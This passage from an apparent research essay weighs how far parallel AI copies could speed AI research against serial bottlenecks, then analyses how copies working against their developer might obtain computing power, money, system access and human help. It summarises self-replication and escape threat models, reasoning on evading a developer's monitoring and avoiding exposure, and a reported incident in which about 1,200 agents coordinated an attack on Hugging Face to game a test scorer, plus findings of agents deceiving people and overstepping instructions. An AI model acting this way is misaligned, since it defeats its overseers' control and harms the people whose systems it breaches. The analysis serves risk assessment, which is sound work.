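They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold each year. They set the third number at 6.5, meaning that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. The product is then greater than 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%.

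The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. They add that the effect per point seems to be growing, so the feedback could become strong enough in the near future.

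The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering all stages of development, that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If research inputs still grew threefold, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But research inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

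Another way to estimate the effect of a more capable model is to compare it with extra copies. Older estimates imply that a one-point gain on the index adds about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. The gain in total research effort then depends on what share of its research budget a company spends on running copies. That share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share.

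Even a strong feedback loop may last only briefly if AI speeds up just one part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing needs to almost zero would cut the total by almost half, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, with the process that AI can't improve in place of the serial fraction.

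Better data would require companies to vary the number of researchers on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, possibly with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would give a rough value of λ for a doubling of staff, but managers have no experience of a workforce a thousand times as large.

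## Which parts of a research programme must happen in order

The exponent λ combines everything that makes extra researchers less useful, so we can't use it to tell which part of a project holds up the rest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The results lead to new ideas, and the cycle starts again. A typical project therefore goes from an idea to a small experiment, an interpretation of the results, a larger experiment and, if the idea still looks good, a full training run of a new model.

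| Step | What many copies can do at once | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search and ideas | read different papers, propose independent ideas | ideas that build on results nobody has yet |
| Writing code | write separate parts or rival versions | merging and testing |
| Small experiments | run a sweep (one experiment repeated with many settings) | any experiment whose design depends on the last result |
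| Interpretation | check different explanations | the end of the experiment |
| Larger experiment | watch for faults | the choice of what to test, then the run itself |
| Full training run | watch for faults | the run itself |

Experiments vary widely in length. In a study of automated alignment research described below, each training run took about 30 minutes. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues in their paper on an intelligence explosion. More than 4,000 half-hour experiments could be run one after another in that time. The steps within a training run must also happen in order, because each adjustment to the model's weights starts from the result of the previous one. Adding more AI copies therefore doesn't allow the last week of training to be done before the earlier weeks.

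Suppose a project needs five rounds of small experiments, each designed from the results of the last. Each round takes nine days of reading, coding and interpretation and one day of computer time. A larger experiment then takes six days of work and 14 days of computer time, and a full training run takes another 90 days. All these figures except the 90 days are illustrative. The project takes 160 days in total. If AI copies could do all the reading, coding and interpretation instantly, it would still take 109 days, making it only 1.5 times as fast. If the project could stop before the full training run, the same change would cut it from 70 days to 19, making it 3.7 times as fast.

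Developers can sometimes avoid a full training run. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. More efficient training would also let a model reach a given level of ability sooner. They don't know how far either approach can go, and they found no direct evidence of how much long training runs slow progress.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine the workforce in Davidson and Houlden's model, in which 30 copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the copies had their own computing power, and the computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Each researcher estimated how much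 faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how much faster AI would progress overall.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 for the next 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, about 3 for 10 |
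| 5 | no estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 |

The imagined company has 900 times as much thinking power as before, yet the highest estimate is that general progress becomes 20 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, about 5% of the work gets no faster if the speed-up is 20, and 67% if it is 1.5.

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said that experiments already had to wait for computing power. They disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. For example, one researcher thought that replacing large experiments with small ones wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while another thought it would do so tenfold. The copies could speed up small experiments the most, because writing the code takes most of the time these need. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher said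 that training on human ratings of a model's answers may not improve GPT-2, although it works with the larger GPT-3.

The researchers disagreed just as much about whether the copies would choose better experiments. One argued that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve on their choices. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, and that the copies might find more of these. A third idea was that the copies could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

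The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks and think the group best represents people who expect fairly rapid progress. The scenario also increases the copies' speed and number together, so the answers don't show what 30 copies working at human speed would add. One researcher doubted that numbers alone would help much, because the work might be hard to divide and the copies might spend their time reviewing each other's code.

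### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones whose growth model contains λ), approaches the same question with a model of research tasks. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, people can do every task, and machines can do a share γ of them. Progress is proportional to

[∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

where r(j) is the output of task j and θ is a negative number that sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is close to zero, plenty of output from one task can largely make up for too little from another. As θ becomes more negative, the scarcest output matters more, until it alone determines the pace.

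A research team with a fixed budget then divides its money between people and machines in the best possible way. Let C be the number of times more output a dollar buys from a machine than from a person, on the tasks machines can do. Dividing Jones's formula for the rate of progress by the rate without any machines gives

speed-up = [(1 − γ) + γ × C^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = θ/(θ − 1)

When bottlenecks are as strong as possible, k is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with C replacing the number of workers and 1 − γ the serial fraction. The table shows the maximum speed-up when machines are infinitely good at their share of the tasks.

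| Share of tasks machines can do | Strongest bottlenecks | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The strength of the bottlenecks therefore matters as much as the share of tasks that AI can do, and nobody has measured it for AI research. In the model, better machines also bring diminishing gains if they don't take over new tasks. When machines do half the tasks and cost as much as people for the same output, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.5%. If they are already 100 times as cost-effective as people and θ is −1, another 1% speeds it up by only 0.09%.

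Jones does not put his tasks in any order, however, and he measures speed-up as progress per dollar. When machines save money on some tasks, the team spends it on the rest, for example by hiring more people. The extra spending speeds up tasks that people can share, but it cannot shorten a step of fixed length. Learning what a drug does over decades of use is an extreme example, which Anthropic gives in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If research contains many such steps, the limit on speed can be lower than Jones's formula suggests.

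### Speed against numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished more sharply between having faster researchers and having more of them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky takes the chip maker Intel as evidence that industrial research has such depth. Intel could have afforded, with some difficulty, to hire twice as many researchers, but it had not done so to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

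Yudkowsky believes that science in general gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. There were far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he thinks progress did not increase in proportion. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. To illustrate how poorly many people's abilities combine, he cites a 1999 chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The team played far better than its best individual members could, but Kasparov won after four months. Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

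If the cause is that discoveries must build on each other, AI copies would face the same limit. But Yudkowsky thinks the most likely causes are human ones, such as poor funding decisions, or scientists who never give up an old theory and hold back their field until they retire. He also notes that AI systems could copy a skill from one member to all the others, which Kasparov's opponents could not do. His argument is therefore evidence that human science is hard to split among many people, but much weaker evidence that research would be hard to split among AI copies.

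He offers a useful test of what limits a field. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits them more than equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so if they thought twice as fast, they would mainly spend the time saved waiting for those instruments. By this test, large-scale AI research resembles astronomy if its experiments have to wait for chips, as one of Forethought's interviewees described. Theoretical mathematics has no equipment to wait for, so it would gain the most from faster thinking.

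### Separate problems and a single theory

In mathematics, too, the time saved by using many copies depends on the goal. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. If the problems are independent and each takes a week, 722 copies can solve them all in a week, whereas one theory with 722 successive week-long steps would take almost 14 years even with 722 copies. A large collection of results is therefore good evidence that a model can solve many problems, but weak evidence that it can quickly build one deep theory. The copies can also leave a problem out of the collection if it proves too hard, whereas a theory with a missing step may be worth little.

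In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, includes work that adding people cannot speed up. He was replying to researchers who defended work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more. He gave a hypothetical in which alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into separate five-year pieces, while the other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

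In the terms used for the software project, the work is 1,000 years and the span is 25, so the parallelism is 40. Forty researchers could finish in 25 years, and 40,000 would need just as long. If AI as capable as people were 26 years away, the programme could finish with a year to spare. A project that completed all 900 years of the parallel work but brought that date forward by two years would make success impossible, because only 24 years would remain for the 25-year span.

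Soares expects alignment research to include some long stretches of work that must happen in order, because theories have developed that way in the past. He thinks general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, required someone to spend years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks fields tend to develop around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation knows those ideas well enough to replace them. If alignment needed three such changes, he doubts five years would be enough, no matter how many talented people joined once the danger was obvious.

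This is a strong argument against relying on the number of copies, but a weaker one if the copies also think faster. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of pure thought would take ten months. A developer can also start a new copy at any time instead of waiting for a new generation of students, though copies with the same training may well begin with the same wrong ideas. The toy model's figures are only illustrative, and Soares gives no estimate of how much alignment research is serial.

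One commenter on the post objected that its examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, while engineering is much easier to split, citing the rapid technical progress of wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, but that a huge number of engineers could help in parallel once somebody works out how to approach it. Another commenter suggested that a complete theory may not be necessary, because practical methods might be good enough to align today's systems, which could then help to align slightly more capable ones before anyone built them.

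If alignment needs the framework first, extra copies will be of little use until it exists. But if practical methods can stay ahead of each new generation of models, copies may be able to share most of the work.

### Ten alignment failures that copies could work on

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers work on ten known alignment faults, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it in a small open model.

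The study combines most of the arrangements discussed so far. Four other agents first survey the literature. Each of the five copies then proposes a method, writes it up, waits for an automated check of its code and trains the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scores the result on several tests. Each copy works as a relay, starting every new attempt in a fresh session with a file of what it has already tried. The five copies share their code and scores on a forum during a run of up to 48 hours.

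On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the copies had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours designing methods for seven of the faults. The copies overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the copies because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the copies' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

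Sharing results seems to have helped. In a test on flattery, the copies closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. The main runs all used five copies, so they don't show what fifty would add. The gain might be modest, since the copies tended to try similar methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed the same basic approach, and on power-seeking, 95% did.

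Soares's rule of thumb is that research is more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, and more serial the more it depends on having the right theory. By that rule, the alignment work in this study splits well. People had already identified the faults and written the tests, so copies could try many methods without understanding why a model deceives. The study therefore doesn't refute his claim about theory. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude problems that people can't easily judge, such as finding out what a model knows but does not say.

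The results support the commenter who thought practical methods might be enough. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour test covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore correct many known faults in a stronger one, at least as measured by this test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

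Even practical work becomes more serial when experiments take longer. With 150 attempts per fault, each of the five copies went through about 30 rounds. If a round took a week instead of an hour or two, 30 rounds would take seven months. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to cause such delays, because these faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days and may require many long runs to observe. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Extra copies could widen that gap, because they help most where results are quick and easy to measure.

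### When the question is open-ended

A research question without a score to improve is much harder for today's agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the questions, then reviewed the agent's papers.

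The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original authors, so the ideas were not the main problem, but they dismissed these directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Automated reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later named, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

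Serial steps can't explain these failures, because both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. More copies might have pursued several of the early ideas at once, but some agent would still have had to spot which result was worth following, and these agents were poor at that. Passing the work to a fresh copy might have helped if that copy had been more willing to abandon a bad plan. The study did not test either arrangement.

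Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same weaknesses. Newer models may do better, but poor judgement limited the tested models more than lack of time did. It would be an even bigger problem for Soares's 25-year pieces of theory, because a wrong direction there could waste years of work.

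### What the laboratories' own figures show

Anthropic already uses many AI copies, and reports about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform. By its own rating, Claude led 1% of its AI research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, with only high-level human supervision. Yet in its September system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

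Progress might not double even without serial steps, so this does not prove that they hold research back. If copies did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, progress would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also assists with much of the remaining work, so the actual gain could be larger.

Several other explanations fit the same figures. Computing power may be the limit, because thousands of agents running experiments have to share the same chips. People may be too slow to check the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The agents' work may also not be good enough. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Many of the 30,000 agents may also be repeating each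 other's work or doing something other than research.

Serial steps also delay evidence of a speed-up. If better agents sped up the design of a new model in August and training took three months, the gain wouldn't appear in a finished model until November at the earliest. A figure from September therefore can't rule out a speed-up that began in August.

The companies could separate these explanations with data they probably already have. For each project, they could record how long it spent waiting for a run to finish, for free chips, for a person's approval or for a usable idea. Waiting for free chips would suggest a shortage that money can relieve, while waiting for a run that already had all the chips it could use would suggest a true dependency. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much computing power, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes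 such as training runs hold back their research.

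## Acquiring computing power, money and access to systems

Copies working against their developer's wishes would need computing power to run on, money to pay for it, or access to other people's systems. Getting any of these depends on outside people, companies and equipment, which often take much longer to complete a step than the copies do.

### Building a data centre

Building a data centre is the slowest way to get computing power. One well-documented case is the campus in Abilene, Texas, where the company Crusoe put up eight buildings for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project. The dates in the table come from the research institute Epoch AI, Baxtel's *Lancium*, Cleanview and Construction Equipment Guide.

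| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | the landowner, Lancium, makes a development deal with the city |
| 31 May 2024 | crews begin clearing land for the first two buildings |
| December 2024 | the first building's shell is complete and its fit-out begins; Crusoe orders gas turbines |
| June 2025 | the first racks of AI chips arrive |
| March 2026 | a contractor finishes energising the campus's high-voltage substation |
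| April 2026 | about 200 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment is running |
| by November 2026 | all of the planned 824 MW is running |

The campus reached full operation 24 to 30 months after land clearing began and about five years after the deal with the city.

Much of this work already ran in parallel. Crews worked on several buildings at once, and filings quoted by Construction Equipment Guide show that fitting out the first building was planned to overlap with its construction. Done one after the other, the two jobs would have taken about 21 months instead of 15. Some steps still had to wait for others, because crews can't install racks before a building has a roof or test them without power and cooling. In its data on data centre construction times, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

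The later stages ran behind schedule. Under the original plan, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*, the first two buildings would have power in the first half of 2025 and the other six would be complete by mid-2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* still listed only the first two as running and moved its estimate for the last two from July to November.

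Electricity was probably on the critical path for part of that time. Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, reports that Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant at Abilene because the grid could not yet supply enough power, and was still waiting for more grid capacity in September. But Epoch changed its date for the last two buildings after reviewing their state, so construction may have been the limit there.

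Abilene was not unusually slow. Large sites take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch figures reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, five other Stargate sites that broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026 should be complete in the last quarter of 2028, roughly three years after they started.

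### Queues for power and equipment

Before a new power plant or data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, blames these studies for much of the delay in getting connected. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to commercial operation.

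These figures are for power plants. A data centre can sometimes connect sooner, but it may have to wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when power is short. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for. TechRadar's *America is building data centers* cites a report by the rating agency Moody's of long equipment lead times and delays of up to seven years for some projects.

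A thousand AI copies could fill in a thousand applications in a day, but the queue for grid connections already has too many. Developers have asked for 1,066 gigawatts (GW) of connections for American data centres, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'*. That equals about 83% of the country's large-scale generating capacity, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of the requested amount. Many developers file the same project with several utilities to see which can deliver first. This may help a single developer, but it gives grid operators more projects to study. Utilities have responded by asking for financial commitments. After Exelon began to require them, the data-centre demand that it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW.

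Changing the procedure could help more than adding applicants. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has studied requests from large users individually, and Seyfarth Shaw (2026) puts those requests at 474 GW. In June, ERCOT's board voted to recommend a one-time process that assesses qualifying requests together (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, 2026, *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections*). If it works, the process will remove some of the waiting between studies, but it will not add any power lines.

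Buying electrical transformers, AI chips and the memory chips used with them raises a similar problem. A buyer can order early or outbid someone else, but having more people place orders does not increase what the factories can make this year. New factories also take a long time to build.

AI copies could still save time by comparing thousands of sites and picking one that already has spare power, which might avoid a wait of several years. They could also try to save time by designing a campus with its own power plant. Such plants exist or are planned at four of the seven Stargate sites. But Epoch doesn't project earlier completion dates for the new sites with their own power than for those that rely on the grid, although the sites differ in size and other ways.

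Long schedules also do not prevent fast growth, because companies start many projects years ahead. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An AI system that gained control of a nearly finished data centre would avoid most of the years it takes to build one.

### Renting, buying or being given computing power

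An AI system could start small without building anything. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how AI developers first rented modest amounts of computing power, then bought tens of thousands of chips, which took long negotiations and deliveries, and then built data centres. Lead times grew with each change. A group of copies could follow the same path and would face the slowest steps only if it wanted a very large amount of computing power.

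Renting chips would also be much harder to notice than building a data centre. Epoch tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, and one that needs as much power as a city is hard to hide during construction. Epoch estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, so a thousand rented H100s would be about 0.005% of the total.

The quickest route is to use computing power that somebody has already provided. A developer that runs thousands of copies on its own research has paid for the chips and given the copies access to them. These copies would not have to earn money or pass an identity check, but they would have to hide their own project from the developer. This route is limited by how closely the developer monitors the use of its chips.

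### How threat models describe an AI system gathering resources

Several published threat models describe how an AI system might obtain resources without permission. Google DeepMind and others proposed one in 2023, a loop in which a system earns money, buys resources, copies and improves itself, and then earns more. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises this model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a similar agent that pays its own running costs from online work and spreads across cloud platforms so that no single shutdown ends it.

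*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent spends several weeks quietly obtaining more computing power and copying itself outside its developer's systems. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several outside copies are already running and can raise money for more.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, lists four abilities that a system would need to replicate itself: obtaining its own weights, installing itself on other machines, getting money or computing power, and staying out of human control.

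| Threat model | Time | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's loop | repeats continually | a growing network |
| *Self-Sovereign Agent* | long-term operation | copies on several cloud platforms |
| *Signals in the Noise* | several weeks | several outside copies |
| *RepliBench* | control evaded "for extended periods" | copies across a network of machines |

These models require one copy at the start rather than thousands, but that copy must escape and then earn more than it costs to run.

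METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

#### Earning money in parallel

Online work is easy to split among many copies because one sale or small job rarely depends on another. A thousand copies could do a thousand jobs at once, as long as there were enough customers. Using the earnings to add copies is more sequential, since the money has to arrive before it can pay for another copy.

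Suppose a copy works for five days and waits 25 days for payment, and the profit then pays for one more copy. The group doubles every 30 days, so a single copy needs ten rounds, or 300 days, to become more than a thousand. If customers paid immediately, this would take 50 days. Starting with 32 copies instead of one would save only five of the ten rounds. In practice growth would probably slow as the copies competed for the same customers and pushed down prices.

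Banks, cloud companies and marketplaces also check who their customers are. In *RepliBench*, the models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check. AISI concluded that without human helpers, the models would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services. The seven models it tested are now old, and AISI expected later ones to do much better on this test. The best of them had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 types of task, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest versions.

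#### When one failure exposes the rest

Extra attempts are useful when a failure does no harm, but dangerous when it can lead an investigator to the whole group, for example through a shared payment account. Suppose each attempt to obtain a resource has a 1% chance of success, a 1% chance of exposing every copy, and otherwise has no effect. If a hundred copies try at once, the chance of at least one success without exposure is 23%. A single copy making up to a hundred attempts in turn, and stopping at the first success, has a 43% chance. The hundred copies finish in the time of one attempt but are only about half as likely to succeed without exposure, because they cannot call off the other 99 attempts once one has worked.

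Keeping the attempts separate would reduce this risk, but the copies share the same weights and probably behave alike. Once a company recognises one copy's behaviour, it can look for the others and warn other companies. Cooperation between cloud providers and banks would therefore be most effective against a group that relies on having many copies.

### Breaking into computer systems

Many AI copies can look for weaknesses in different organisations at the same time, because checking one organisation does not depend on the results from another. Going deep into a single organisation's network is more sequential, because each stage provides the access or information needed for the next.

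AISI has measured the serial part with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in three. The newer version also completed a second simulated environment, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

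If every step were equally hard and failures were independent, completing three attempts in ten would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and completing six in ten would require 98.4%. A small gain in reliability would therefore double the share of complete attacks. But at a constant 96.3%, an average attempt would get through about 18 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. This suggests that the steps were not equally hard and that it failed more often at the later ones, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

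Ten copies would be more likely than one to complete the attack, but any copy that succeeded would still have to go through all 32 steps. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a defended network, ten attempts would also give the defenders ten chances to notice, and a single alarm could lead them to shut out every copy.

#### About 1,200 agents on one message board

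The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which Chan and colleagues describe, shows how a large group can divide such work. Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated it at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat.

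One agent set up a message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The group developed much of the structure that human managers would have given it. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. The agents invented signals for claiming shared resources and telling others to stop, but these did not always prevent conflicts, and the coordinator reported duplicated work.

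Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Reaching them is stronger evidence of what many agents can do together than finishing faster would be. Some agents agreed to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Others recruited volunteers with little budget left. A single agent can't run an experiment that ends its own session and then use the result, unless another copy takes over.

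The attack also had stages that the agents could not skip, however many of them there were. Early on 11 July one agent found an opening, and after another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped their other work to join in. That afternoon a third agent's discovery gave the group deeper access. Before each discovery, the other agents could only search for it or work on something else. The investigation does not show how much longer ten agents would have taken than 700.

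In the incident, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way, and they put a large part of their joint effort into trying to get around that check. Hundreds of agents with the same training and the same message board did not correct the mistake, and the board may have helped it spread.

By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because these runs had ended and partly because the attack had yielded nothing useful about the scorer. To continue for months, the group would have needed new coordinators to take over as earlier ones' runs ended. The episode lasted five days, and the agents ran on computing power that OpenAI was already providing.

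### Persuading people

An AI system could also try to get resources by persuading people to hand them over. Thousands of copies could each talk to a different person, and no conversation would have to wait for another. In *RepliBench*, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But simulated people can answer immediately, so these results are weak evidence of how long it takes to win a real person's trust.

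Trust usually builds over repeated contact, and the other person sets the pace. If someone needs 20 exchanges before agreeing to a large request and replies once a day, the process takes 20 days. A thousand AI copies could build a thousand such relationships at once, but each would still take 20 days. The copies might need fewer exchanges if they made each message more convincing, but sending messages more often would probably make the person suspicious.

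Running more copies helps most when any of many people could provide what the project needs, such as one donor among a million people or one employee willing to help, and much less when a particular official must sign a permit. Large campaigns also risk exposure, because people who are approached in similar ways can compare what they were told, and one public warning may end conversations that have been going well for weeks.

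Some decisions also have a fixed date. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Copies could have run a separate campaign in each of those places at the same time, but a campaign that began a week before the vote would have had only a week to win people's trust, however many copies took part.
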